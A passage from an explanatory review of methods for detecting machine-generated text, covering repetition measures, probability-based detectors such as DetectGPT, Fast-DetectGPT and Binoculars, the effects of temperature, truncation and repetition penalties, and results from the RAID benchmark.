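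| Genre | Human nDMD | Machine nDMD |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 7.49 | 6.53 |
| Peer reviews | 8.85 | 7.10 |
| Reddit answers | 8.86 | 6.67 |
| WikiHow articles | 8.98 | 7.68 |
| Wikipedia articles | 8.60 | 7.20 |
| All | 8.47 | 6.76 |

Human text had higher nDMD scores than machine text in every genre, but the scores of individual texts overlap a good deal, with standard deviations of 1.78 for human text and 1.42 for machine text. If both sets of scores formed bell curves, nDMD alone would have an AUROC of about 0.77.

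Longer texts also tend to have a higher nDMD, so differences in length could inflate the gap between human and machine text. To check, Wang, Ding and He compared random excerpts of equal length. Human text still scored higher overall, and the gap widened as the excerpts got longer.

The only clear exception among the model-genre pairs was abstracts by the open model BLOOMz, which averaged 8.19, above the human average of 7.49. Wang, Ding and He point out that abstracts are short and that BLOOMz scores high on short texts. These abstracts were also the only English texts in the dataset generated with a repetition penalty, which could raise the score. But BLOOMz scored about 8.3 in three other genres without a penalty, so the penalty may have had little effect.

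### How much spacing adds to word counts

Wang, Ding and He trained simple classifiers on three sets of features: the count of each token, the spacing of each token (its nDMD value), and both together. With one model and one genre at a time, and Llama 3's tokenizer, accuracy was 98.6% for counts, 98.9% for spacing and 99.3% for both. The difference between counts and spacing could be chance, but the gain from combining them is statistically significant. With one of the other three tokenizers, which splits text into whole words, spacing was less accurate than counts (95.4% against 96.6%).

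A harder test used many models and sources, with different ones for training and testing. Accuracy fell to 66.3% for counts, 67.8% for spacing and 69.0% for both. On the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of texts found, the two together reached 66.8%, compared with 73.4% for a classifier based on RoBERTa. Adding spacing to word counts therefore helps by only one to three percentage points.

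Whether human or machine text repeats more may also depend on the texts compared. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) measured repetition at close range in 120 machine texts and 240 human ones. The human texts had much more, averaging 16.39 against 6.87 for the machine texts, though human texts in the M4 data tended to reuse words at longer distances.

### Length, genre and temperature

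Short texts contain few repeats. None of the 300-character documents in the GPT-2 experiment contained more than one of the recurring phrases. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) measured repetition with gzip, a program that shrinks files by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones. In one set of texts, machine-written texts became increasingly compressible after about 20 sentences, while human-written ones did not. But among social media posts, those by AI agents were slightly less compressible than those from Reddit.

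Some human genres repeat a great deal. *Are most sentences unique?* (2025) found that duplicates made up 0.8% of sentences in presidential inaugural addresses and 55.8% in CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children. Literature can also be very repetitive. Massaro reports a 4-gram duplication rate of 0.58 for Samuel Beckett's prose piece *Lessness*, compared with 0.24 for a memoir generated by ChatGPT.

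Genre also affects repetition across documents. In *Towards Green Text Generation*, van den Bosch (2026) used greedy decoding to have the open model Mistral 7B continue 100 documents from each of three genres. In the generated EU legal texts, 73.6% of the distinct four-token sequences also occurred in another legal text, compared with 26.7% for encyclopedia articles. Yet the legal texts had the least repetition within a single document. Van den Bosch attributes the overlap to the formulaic language of legislation, which human drafters also use. Recipes, contracts and songs with refrains should raise the same problem, so a comparison across documents needs human texts of the same genre.

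A shared phrase is also weak evidence about any one document. In the nucleus sampling test, humans wrote four in ten of the documents with a recurring phrase. A teacher with a single essay has no collection to search for shared phrases, and nDMD scores overlap too much to be reliable on their own.

Neither Gallé and colleagues nor Wang, Ding and He varied the temperature. The whale example suggests that a temperature of 0.5 would make shared phrases about as common as tight top-k sampling does, and that 1.5 would make them rarer than pure sampling does. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that differences in word frequency between human and machine text persisted regardless of temperature, but it counted single words. In the whale example, lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 0.5 makes a match on one token about 2.4 times as likely, and one on five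 tokens in a row about 80 times as likely.

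## Detectors that score how predictable a text is

Even with a single essay, a detector can measure how well a language model predicts the text. The simplest zero-shot detectors compare this score with a fixed threshold. Later ones compare it with the scores of similar texts, or with the score expected under the model's own predictions.

### The assumption that machine text is more probable

The simplest score is the average log-probability of the text,

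(1/n) Σ ln p(x_i)

where n is the number of tokens and p(x_i) is the probability that the scoring model gives to token i after the tokens before it. This is the average surprisal with the sign reversed. A detector that uses it flags texts above a threshold, on the assumption that machine text looks more probable to a language model than human text does. Researchers still use the score as a baseline, for example in *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors on Chinese text.

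The whale example shows how temperature affects this assumption. Suppose the scoring model also wrote the machine text, and suppose human writers choose "beach" 40% of the time and "ice" 15%, while the model gives them probabilities of 50% and 5%. The model's average log-probability for the human choices is −1.56. For pure sampling the average is −1.33, so machine text is more probable by 0.23 nats per token. At T = 0.5 the machine average rises to −0.96 and the gap widens to 0.61. At T = 1.5 the gap is 0.05, and at T = 2 the machine text is slightly less probable than the human text.

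If human writers chose words exactly as the model predicts, sampling at any temperature above 1 would make machine text less probable than human text. A model's errors can have the same effect at a temperature of 1, as in the GPT-2 comparison by Holtzman and colleagues.

### DetectGPT: comparing a text with rewritten versions

A fixed threshold also fails when some subjects are harder to predict than others. *DetectGPT* addresses this by comparing each text with slightly altered copies of itself. The detector works as follows:

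1. It blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are missing.
2. T5, a Google model that can fill gaps in a text, writes replacements.
3. It repeats these two steps to produce about 100 rewritten versions.
4. The scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of each rewrite.
5. It subtracts the rewrites' average from the original's log-probability and divides by the rewrites' standard deviation.

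In symbols, the score is

[ln p(x) − average of ln p(x′)] / s

where x is the original, x′ stands for the rewrites and s is their standard deviation. The division by s adds only about 0.02 to the AUROC.

The hypothesis is that a model's own text sits near a local peak of probability, so that almost any small change makes it less probable. A human text has no special place in the model's probabilities, so a change may move it up or down. Mathematically, the score approximates the curvature of the log-probability around the text. If f is a smooth function and z a small random step that is equally likely in either direction, the slope cancels out on average and

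f(x) − average of f(x + z) ≈ −tr(H)/2

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. The score is large and positive when the function bends downward on all sides. Texts are not points in a smooth space, so the argument treats T5's rewrites as small steps between texts of similar meaning.

The method is slow, since the scoring model has to read about 100 extra texts for each document. It also depends on T5 producing sensible replacements. Detection was poor in one test that used random words instead.

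### Fast-DetectGPT: comparing each token with what the model expected

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the rewriting. The scoring model reads the text once, and at every position the detector compares the log-probability of the actual token with the average log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own probabilities. The score is

Σ (ln p(x_i) − μ_i) / √(Σ σ_i²)

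where μ_i is the average that the model expects at position i and σ_i² is the variance around it. Since μ_i is the entropy with the sign reversed, the top of the fraction is simply the text's log-probability plus the entropy at all its positions.

At the whale position, μ is −1.33 and σ is 0.71. The token "beach" contributes +0.64, "shore" −0.28 and "ice" −1.66. These contributions average 0 under pure sampling and +0.38 at T = 0.5. A hundred similar, independent steps at T = 0.5 give a total score of 5.3.

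The entropy term corrects for how open the choice of token is at each position. Bao and colleagues tested five models released between 2019 and 2022, each scoring its own text. Log-probability alone had an average AUROC of 0.87, and entropy alone had 0.50, no better than guessing, but the combined score reached 0.99. DetectGPT reached 0.96 but took about 22 hours on a set of news articles that Fast-DetectGPT finished in 4 minutes.

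The paper reports typical scores of about 3 for machine text and 0 for human text. Pure samples from the scoring model would also average 0, so a score of 3 must come from a lower temperature, truncation, or a difference between the model that wrote the text and the one that scored it.

The score also depends on length, because the formula's numerator grows in proportion to the number of tokens while its denominator grows roughly with the square root of that number. In the whale example at T = 0.5, the score is 5.3 for 100 tokens and 10.7 for 400. Comparing long machine texts with short human ones can therefore inflate the AUROC.

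### Binoculars: dividing by what a second model leads one to expect

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, use two closely related models and divide where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts. If p is the scoring model and q is the second model, the score is

Σ −ln p(x_i) / Σ_i Σ_v q_i(v) × (−ln p_i(v))

where v runs over the vocabulary. The top is the surprisal of the actual text. The bottom is the cross-entropy, the surprisal the scoring model would have recorded on average if the second model had picked every token. By default the scoring model is Falcon-7B-Instruct and the second model is Falcon-7B, the version without training to follow instructions. A low score indicates machine text, and the default threshold is 0.901.

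Hans and colleagues explain the need for the division with what they call the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply was predictable given the request, but a detector has only the reply, and "capybara" and "astrophysics" are unlikely to appear in the same sentence without such a request. The average surprisal was 2.20, above the typical values for both human and machine text. The cross-entropy was also high, so the ratio of the two was 0.73, which correctly marks the text as machine-written.

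The table applies three scores to the whale example, using the invented human choices described above. The Binoculars calculation uses assumed second-model probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10 for the five tokens.

| Text | Average log-probability | Fast-DetectGPT, 100 tokens | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | −0.96 | 5.3 | 0.64 |
| Top-p 0.8 | −1.12 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Pure sampling | −1.33 | 0 | 0.89 |
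| T = 1.5 | −1.51 | −2.5 | 1.01 |
| T = 2 | −1.61 | −3.9 | 1.07 |
| Human | −1.56 | −3.3 | 1.05 |

Correcting for how hard each position is to predict does not remove the effect of temperature. All three scores pass the human value between T = 1.5 and T = 2, and Dubois and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars fail on real text generated above T = 1.

### Truncation and temperature in tests on older models

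*DetectGPT* tested the effect of truncation with five older models, from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion), none of them trained to follow instructions. Each model continued the first 30 tokens of news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and Reddit stories, then scored its own text. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Texts | Score | Reported as pure sampling | Top-k 40 | Top-p 0.96 |
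|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Log-probability | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| News | DetectGPT | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wikipedia | Log-probability | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia | DetectGPT | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Stories | Log-probability | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Stories | DetectGPT | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Truncation improved detection by log-probability by up to nine points and detection by DetectGPT by at most two. DetectGPT had less room to improve, and comparing a text with its rewrites already provided much of the evidence.

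Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) varied the temperature on the same three kinds of text in *DetectLLM*, again with older models, the newest being the first Llama. They also proposed two scores based on token rank. LRR divides a text's total surprisal by the sum of the logarithms of its token ranks, and it is higher for machine text. In the whale example, LRR is 2.6 under pure sampling and 4.4 at T = 0.5. NPR works like DetectGPT but compares the average log-rank of the rewrites with that of the original.

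| Temperature | Log-probability | LRR | DetectGPT | NPR | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

Log-probability was the weakest of the first four scores at T = 1 and nearly perfect at T = 0.5, where it beat DetectGPT by 13 points with much less computation. DetectGPT's performance hardly changed with temperature and was worst at the lowest one. Su and colleagues give no reason, but repetition may explain this. When a phrase occurs several times, T5 can copy the missing words from another occurrence, so the rewrites are nearly as probable as the original.

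At the usual settings, lowering the temperature can make text easier to detect than truncation does. On news articles, *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (2024) reports an average AUROC for Fast-DetectGPT of 0.86 with top-k 40, 0.93 with top-p 0.96 and 0.99 at T = 0.8.

Detection also depends on which model wrote the text. *TempTest* (Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall, 2025) tested Fast-DetectGPT on 50-token texts written at T = 0.8, with the generating model as the scoring model. Its average AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-2 XL and 0.86 for Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. For log-probability, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.71. The high scores in the two tables above are therefore weak evidence of how well detection works on newer models, even at the same settings.

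### The entropy score changes direction

In the last column of the temperature table, high average entropy counts as a sign of machine text. Gehrmann and colleagues proposed the opposite rule in 2019, reasoning that a model would be more certain about its own text. *DetectGPT* reversed the rule because, in its tests, machine text more often had the higher entropy.

In the sweep, neither high nor low entropy identified machine text at every temperature. Treating high entropy as the sign of machine text gave an AUROC of 0.52 at T = 1 and 0.26 at T = 0.5. Treating low entropy as the sign turns 0.26 into 0.74, and Su and colleagues recommend doing this at low temperatures. They still consider the score unusable in practice because it is close to guessing over much of the temperature range.

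Unlike log-probability, the entropy at a position does not depend on the token the writer chose there. After "The whale was found on the", the entropy is 1.33 nats whether the next word is "beach" or "ice". The choice only affects the entropy at later positions. Text sampled at a low temperature consists of common phrases, some of them repeated, which lower the entropy of what follows, while the odd words that accumulate at a high temperature raise it.

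Genre can also change whether high or low entropy indicates machine text. With the high-entropy rule, *DetectGPT* reports an average AUROC of 0.57 for news and 0.38 for stories at the same sampling setting. Later work has not settled on one rule. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes the entropy baseline as one where lower values indicate machine text. A published AUROC for entropy is hard to interpret unless the paper states which rule it used.

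### What a theorem guarantees near T = 0

Fast-DetectGPT is meant to give model-written text higher scores than human text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* that, as the temperature approaches 0, human text can't score higher on average than the model's text, however humans write. The proof assumes that the detector uses the same model that wrote the text, at the same temperature.

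The proof rewrites the score in terms of logits. At each position, log-probabilities differ from logits divided by T only by a constant, which disappears when the expected value is subtracted. The 1/T then cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving a numerator based on each actual token's logit minus the expected logit under the model. Near T = 0 the model almost always picks its top token, so the expected logit is the highest one available, and no human choice can exceed it. In the whale example, a writer who chooses "beach" scores 0 and one who chooses "shore" scores −0.92 before the division.

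The theorem doesn't extend to T = 1. If human writers chose "beach" 70% of the time and "shore" 30%, their average log-probability would be −0.97, above the model's own expected −1.33, and the detector would rate their text as more machine-like than the model's. Zhou and colleagues accept that logits alone cannot always separate human and model text at high temperatures. Their earlier detector, AdaDetectGPT, learns from examples how much weight to give each level of log-probability.

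The result is also about averages, so it does not show how much the scores of individual texts overlap. It holds only for a detector that knows both the model and the temperature.

### A software default that truncated "pure" samples

In the supplement to *TempTest*, Kempton and colleagues warn that some researchers produced test data with the wrong sampling settings. Many experiments run open models with Hugging Face software, whose default settings included top-k sampling with k = 50. Researchers who set the temperature to 1 but did not switch off top-k got truncated text instead of pure samples. According to the supplement, at least three papers on detection reported results for pure sampling that actually came from top-k 50 text.

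The supplement doesn't name the papers, but the *DetectGPT* figures are hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 comparison by Holtzman and colleagues. In that comparison, pure samples were less predictable than human text, so a log-probability detector should have done worse than guessing. *DetectGPT* reports an AUROC of 0.86 on news and 0.97 on stories for pure samples from a larger GPT-2. It also reports that nucleus samples were easier to detect than top-k 40 samples, although top-k 40 text was much more predictable than nucleus text in the GPT-2 comparison. A top-k of 50 left on in the background would explain both results, because it would restrict the "pure" samples to the 50 most likely tokens at each step and add a second restriction to the nucleus samples.

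Other differences could account for some of this. News articles and Reddit stories may be harder for GPT-2 to predict than the web pages that Holtzman and colleagues used, which would make human text score as less probable.

*DMAP* (Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues, 2026) tested purely sampled text from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, three newer open models not trained to follow instructions. DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars all had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the human texts as more machine-like than the model texts. This agrees with the GPT-2 comparison and shows that a detector can fail at T = 1, without any unusual setting.

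The tests above are probably right about the direction of the effects, since truncation and low temperature do make text more probable, but the size of the effects is in doubt. If the baseline was already truncated, *DetectGPT* understated how much easier truncation makes detection.

### How averaging over tokens hides the signal

Text from chat assistants can look predictable even at T = 1, because training a model to follow instructions tends to make it overconfident. It gives its most likely tokens more probability than human usage warrants, much as a low temperature would. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log-Likelihood, Simpson's Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text* that the advantage this gives detectors is shrinking. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.96 on text from GPT-3.5, 0.79 on GPT-4 and 0.63 on GPT-5.4.

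The three figures come from slightly different tests. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts came from an existing benchmark and were generated with pure sampling, while the GPT-5.4 texts were generated from the same prompts with OpenAI's default settings. The paper attributes the decline to less overconfidence in newer models but doesn't measure overconfidence directly.

The main finding of Kempton and colleagues is that much of the remaining evidence disappears when a detector averages over all tokens. They scored the text with OPT-125M, a small open model, which represents the preceding text as a long list of numbers just before it computes probabilities. The researchers sorted these lists into 50 groups of similar contexts and compared human and GPT-5.4 tokens within each group.

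In one group, the average log-probability was −1.78 for human tokens and −1.18 for GPT-5.4 tokens, a clear gap in the expected direction. In another, it was −4.13 for human tokens and −4.65 for GPT-5.4 tokens, a gap of similar size in the opposite direction. A text with equal numbers of tokens from both groups would average −2.95 if a human wrote it and −2.92 if GPT-5.4 did, so the average barely separates the writers even though each group separates them well.

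A model's average also moves toward the human one if it often writes in contexts where every word is improbable. In a third group, GPT-5.4 had written 86.5% of the tokens, and their average was −3.87, compared with −3.05 for GPT-5.4 overall. This resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. For example, a hospital can have better survival rates than its rival for both mild and severe cases but a worse rate overall because a larger share of its cases are severe.

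Local calibration addresses this by replacing each token's score before averaging. At each position, a small neural network uses the context and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens to predict which scores human text and machine text would produce. The detector then takes the logarithm of the ratio between the observed score's likelihoods under the two predictions, and adds these up over all tokens. The same low probability can therefore count as evidence of human writing in one context and of machine writing in another.

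The table shows AUROCs before and after calibration on the first 200 tokens of each text. DMAP, the method from the paper of that name, lays out the scoring model's candidates for each token on a line from 0 to 1, from most to least probable, and records where the actual token falls. Tokens in pure samples from the scoring model are spread evenly along the line.

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
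|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.56 → 0.92 | 0.51 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.94 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, per token | 0.63 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.87 |
| DMAP | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.96 |

Calibration improved every score in all 30 comparisons, which included peer reviews written by older assistants. On the peer reviews by GPT-4o, uncalibrated Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.29, which means it usually rated human text as more machine-like than GPT-4o's text. Sampling settings can cause the same kind of reversal.

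The gains look smaller at a strict threshold. When each detector could wrongly flag only 1% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 8% of the GPT-5.4 texts before calibration and 19% after. Calibrated DMAP caught 55%.

Calibration also removes the main advantage of a zero-shot detector, because it needs labelled human texts and labelled texts from each model it is meant to detect. When Kempton and colleagues held out one kind of writing from training, the calibrated log-probability score for GPT-5.4 fell from 0.96 to 0.84. That is still far better than the uncalibrated 0.56, but trained classifiers showed the same weakness on GPT-2 text. The experiments used each company's default settings, so they do not show whether a calibration learned at one temperature works at another.

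## Repetition penalties in the RAID benchmark

Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling depend only on the model's probabilities for the next token. A repetition penalty also depends on the text so far, because it lowers the probability of every token that has already occurred. It is meant to prevent loops, but it also penalizes ordinary words, and detectors that measure predictability do badly on the resulting text.

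### How the penalty works

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, proposed the penalty for a language model of that name from the software company Salesforce. They wanted correct answers without loops. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Sydney and Melbourne, so sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer. Greedy decoding always answers Canberra but tends to repeat itself. Their compromise was to decode greedily, or nearly so, and discount the raw score (the logit) of every token the model had already generated:

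q(i) = exp(u(i) / (T × r(i))) / Σ exp(u(j) / (T × r(j)))

Here u(i) is the raw score of token i, and r(i) is the penalty θ if the token has already occurred and 1 otherwise. Keskar and colleagues recommend a θ of about 1.2 with greedy decoding, and say the method works only if the model's probabilities are reliable enough.

Suppose "beach" in the whale example has a raw score of 4.0 and has already occurred, while the other four words have not. Dividing 4.0 by the penalty of 1.2 gives 3.33. This drop of 0.67 multiplies the odds of "beach" by exp(−0.67), or 0.51, so its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.34, and that of "shore" rises from 0.20 to 0.26. The average surprisal under the unchanged model rises from 1.33 to 1.54 nats, slightly higher than at a temperature of 1.5.

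The size of the effect depends on the raw score. Adding 10 to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But the penalty then lowers the raw score of "beach" from 14.0 to 11.67, and its probability drops from 0.50 to 0.09. A penalty of 1.2 can therefore affect one model much more than another, even if both assign the same probabilities before the penalty.

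Dividing by the penalty also causes a problem when the raw score is negative. Dividing −3.0 by 1.2 gives −2.5, which makes the token more likely. Modular's *apply penalties to logits*, a documentation page for software that runs language models, describes a fix in which the program divides positive scores by the penalty and multiplies the others by it, so −3.0 becomes −3.6.

The formula treats a phrase in a loop the same way as a word that any writer would reuse. "The", "of" and the comma occur in almost every passage, and after the first use of each, the formula penalizes it for the rest of the text. Human writers repeat words constantly, as Welleck and colleagues found in Wikipedia articles. The penalty removes a sixth of any positive raw score, so among the tokens already used, those the model rates highest lose the most. Where "the" is the obvious next word, a penalized model may pick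 a less natural word that the text hasn't used yet.

### Frequency and presence penalties

Commercial interfaces usually offer two related settings that subtract from a token's raw score instead of dividing it. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount if the token has already occurred, while a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each occurrence. If "beach" has a raw score of 4.0, a presence penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 3.5 however often the word has appeared, and a frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 3.5 after one occurrence and 2.5 after three.

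Subtracting a penalty has the same effect whether the raw scores are high or low, so a given setting works the same way in every model. But a frequency penalty grows each time a word is repeated, so it strongly suppresses common words in long texts. After "the" has appeared twenty times, a frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers its score by 10 points and divides its odds by about 22,000.

### What RAID contains

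Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a large public benchmark for detectors that includes the repetition penalty among its sampling settings. They collected 14,971 human texts of eight kinds: abstracts of scientific papers, book summaries, BBC news articles, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and introductions to Wikipedia articles. For each text, they gave eleven models a prompt based only on its title, such as "Write a recipe for" followed by the name of the dish.

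Five of the models were available only through their companies' interfaces: GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Cohere's model. The six open models were GPT-2 XL, the chat version of Llama 2 70B, and the chat and base versions of Mistral 7B and MPT-30B. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions and only continues a text.

Every model wrote one text per title by greedy decoding and one by pure sampling. The open models also wrote one more of each with a repetition penalty of 1.2. The closed models offered only presence and frequency penalties, which Dugan and colleagues did not use. This produced about 509,000 machine texts, about 180,000 of them with the repetition penalty. The benchmark's total of over 6 million also includes copies that Dugan and colleagues altered, for example by adding misspellings. The results below exclude those copies.

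The RAID benchmark covers twelve detectors. Each detector's threshold was set separately for each kind of text so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts. Accuracy is the share of machine texts the detector then caught, so random guessing would score 5%, not 50%. One commercial detector, ZeroGPT, could not be set to 5% for some kinds of text. It flagged 48% of the human Wikipedia texts and 52% of the human recipes, so its results are not comparable with the others.

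### Accuracy in the four sampling conditions

The first table gives the percentage of machine texts each detector caught, for the chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral and MPT. RoBERTa is the larger version of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. RADAR is a classifier trained in competition with a paraphrasing program. GPTZero and Originality are commercial products.

| Detector, chat models | Greedy | Greedy + penalty | Pure sampling | Pure sampling + penalty |
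|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 99.9 | 86.6 | 99.7 | 60.6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 98.6 | 74.5 | 96.2 | 40.5 |
| GLTR | 89.8 | 67.5 | 83.9 | 38.3 |
| RoBERTa | 79.7 | 41.1 | 71.4 | 19.5 |
| RADAR | 88.8 | 77.4 | 85.6 | 66.4 |
| GPTZero | 98.8 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 82.5 |
| Originality | 98.6 | 86.3 | 97.7 | 72.5 |
| Average of all 12 | 88.9 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 49.6 |

The second table covers the base models, which are GPT-2, Mistral and MPT.

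| Detector, base models | Greedy | Greedy + penalty | Pure sampling | Pure sampling + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 99.9 | 62.3 | 72.4 | 0.6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 97.8 | 56.1 | 79.7 | 0.6 |
| GLTR | 99.6 | 56.9 | 44.5 | 0.5 |
| RoBERTa | 98.5 | 43.0 | 67.2 | 53.4 |
| RADAR | 91.8 | 63.8 | 48.3 | 31.8 |
| GPTZero | 74.7 | 34.6 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| Originality | 99.9 | 64.1 | 89.0 | 51.2 |
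| Average of all 12 | 86.9 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 16.3 |

The repetition penalty lowered the accuracy of every detector in both tables, whether tokens were chosen greedily or sampled. Dugan and colleagues conclude that it "drastically hurts accuracy for all detectors" and put the decrease at up to 38 points, which matches the average fall for greedy text from the base models, from 86.9% to 48.7%. Some detectors lost far more than this average, including Fast-DetectGPT, which fell by 79 points on purely sampled text from the base models.

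Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR each caught fewer than 1% of the texts in that last condition, when flagging texts at random would have caught 5%. They rated almost all of these machine texts as more human than a typical human text, probably because the machine texts were less predictable. A rule that flagged both unusually high and unusually low scores might have caught many of them, but the benchmark didn't test one.

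Perplexity figures from the same paper fit this explanation. With GPT-2 XL as the scoring model, human texts averaged 21.2 and texts from the MPT base model averaged 66.9, even though half of the MPT texts came from greedy decoding. A few extreme texts can greatly raise such an average, so it is weak evidence about the typical MPT text.

Text from the chat models remained easier to detect. Binoculars still caught 60.6% of it with pure sampling and the penalty. Chat models tend to be overconfident, so the penalty has to change their text more before a detector classifies it as human-written.

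OpenAI trained its RoBERTa classifier on GPT-2 text from greedy decoding, top-k sampling (k = 50) and pure sampling, all without a repetition penalty. On text from the base models, it caught 98.5% of greedy texts without a penalty but only 43.0% with one, fewer than the 53.4% it caught under pure sampling with a penalty. It may have learned to recognize greedy text by its repetition, which the penalty removes. Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in their classifiers.

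### How far the RAID results reach

Detectors' largest failures come from pure sampling with a repetition penalty, a combination that Keskar and colleagues did not recommend. They suggested a penalty of 1.2 for greedy decoding, where loops are common. Pure sampling seldom loops, as Holtzman and colleagues showed in their GPT-2 comparison, so the penalty has little repetition to fix and mostly makes the word choice stranger. RAID didn't measure how the texts read to people, and some of the texts that fooled Binoculars might seem odd to a reader.

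Greedy decoding with a penalty is closer to the penalty's intended use, and it caused smaller but still large losses in detection. Binoculars fell from 99.9% to 86.6% on the chat models and to 62.3% on the base models. The penalty may also have changed the length of the texts, which would affect detection by itself. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), a paper on a small Swedish model based on CTRL's design, found that larger penalties made the model's texts vary more in length.

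The benchmark tested only one penalty strength, and Dubois and colleagues later tried values from 1.05 to 1.30. The results for commercial detectors date from January 2024, and the companies have had time to respond. Dugan says in *Detecting machine generated text*, an article from Penn Engineering at his university, that the company behind Originality has been using RAID to find hidden weaknesses in its detector.

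Dugan and colleagues oppose any use of detectors for discipline or punishment, mainly because of the harm that false accusations do.

### Frequency penalties and low-probability tokens

In June 2026, Guo, Wang and colleagues tested the frequency penalty separately in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*. They argue that detectors lose accuracy by averaging over stock phrases that people and models both use. In news texts, they compared the 15% of tokens that a scoring model found least probable with the rest. Among the least probable tokens, the average probability was 0.0155 for machine text and 0.0016 for human text, a ratio of almost 10. Among the rest, it was 0.524 and 0.380, a ratio of 1.4.

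Their detector, called Uncertainty, therefore ignores most of the text. Its score is

β × L + (1 − β) × H

where L is the average log-probability of the least probable tokens, H is the average entropy at the same positions and β is a weight between 0 and 1. The entropy is a variant named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. In one version it is minus the logarithm of the chance that two independent draws from the model would give the same token, which is 1.12 nats at the whale position. A second detector, Uncertainty++, replaces L with a comparison between those log-probabilities and what the scoring model would expect, much as Fast-DetectGPT does for the whole text.

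For the test, GPT-5 wrote abstracts of scientific papers at various temperatures, top-p thresholds and frequency penalties, and GPT-J, an open model from 2021, was the scoring model. The main competing methods were Lastde and Lastde++, from *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences*, which also measure how the log-probability fluctuates along the text. The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5 abstracts in the main experiment, before these settings were varied.

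| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.73 |
| LRR | 0.69 |
| Lastde | 0.89 |
| Uncertainty | 0.93 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.82 |
| Lastde++ | 0.91 |
| Uncertainty++ | 0.94 |

In this experiment, Uncertainty led Lastde by 4.4 points and Uncertainty++ led Lastde++ by 3.1. The leads grew to an average of 7.5 and 11.6 points across the varied settings. Guo and colleagues report that the older scores got noticeably worse as the frequency penalty rose, while the two new ones stayed fairly steady. The averages also include changes to temperature and top-p, so the penalty accounts for only part of the wider leads. The experiment used only 150 human abstracts, all in one genre, and AUROC doesn't measure how many texts each detector would catch at RAID's strict threshold.

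Guo and colleagues credit the entropy term for the steadiness. If a penalty makes the model choose a token that is ten times less probable, the log-probability at that position falls by 2.3 nats, while the entropy there does not change. But the entropy term contributed little in the one experiment that removed parts of the detector, which used Reddit texts with no penalty. The full Uncertainty++ had an average AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.947 without the entropy term and 0.638 without the log-probability term. Another possible reason for the steadiness is that a frequency penalty falls hardest on common words such as "the". These are usually easy to predict, so a score based only on the least probable tokens mostly leaves them out.

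### How common penalties are in practice

There appear to be no published figures on how often people use these penalties, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *LZ Penalty* (2025), which proposes a new penalty of this kind, describes the standard sampling software as offering temperature, top-k, top-p and a frequency or repetition penalty, so anyone who runs an open model can easily turn one on. Small models may need a penalty, since the Swedish model in *SweCTRL-Mini* produced many repeated phrases without one.

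But *LZ Penalty* also notes that recent leading chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, even for greedy decoding. A student who pastes a question into a chat assistant has little reason to look for one, so RAID's unpenalized columns are the better guide to that case. The penalized columns matter more when someone generates reviews or posts in bulk with a small open model, because they may reasonably use a penalty just to prevent loops, not to avoid detection.

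## One model under 37 sampling settings

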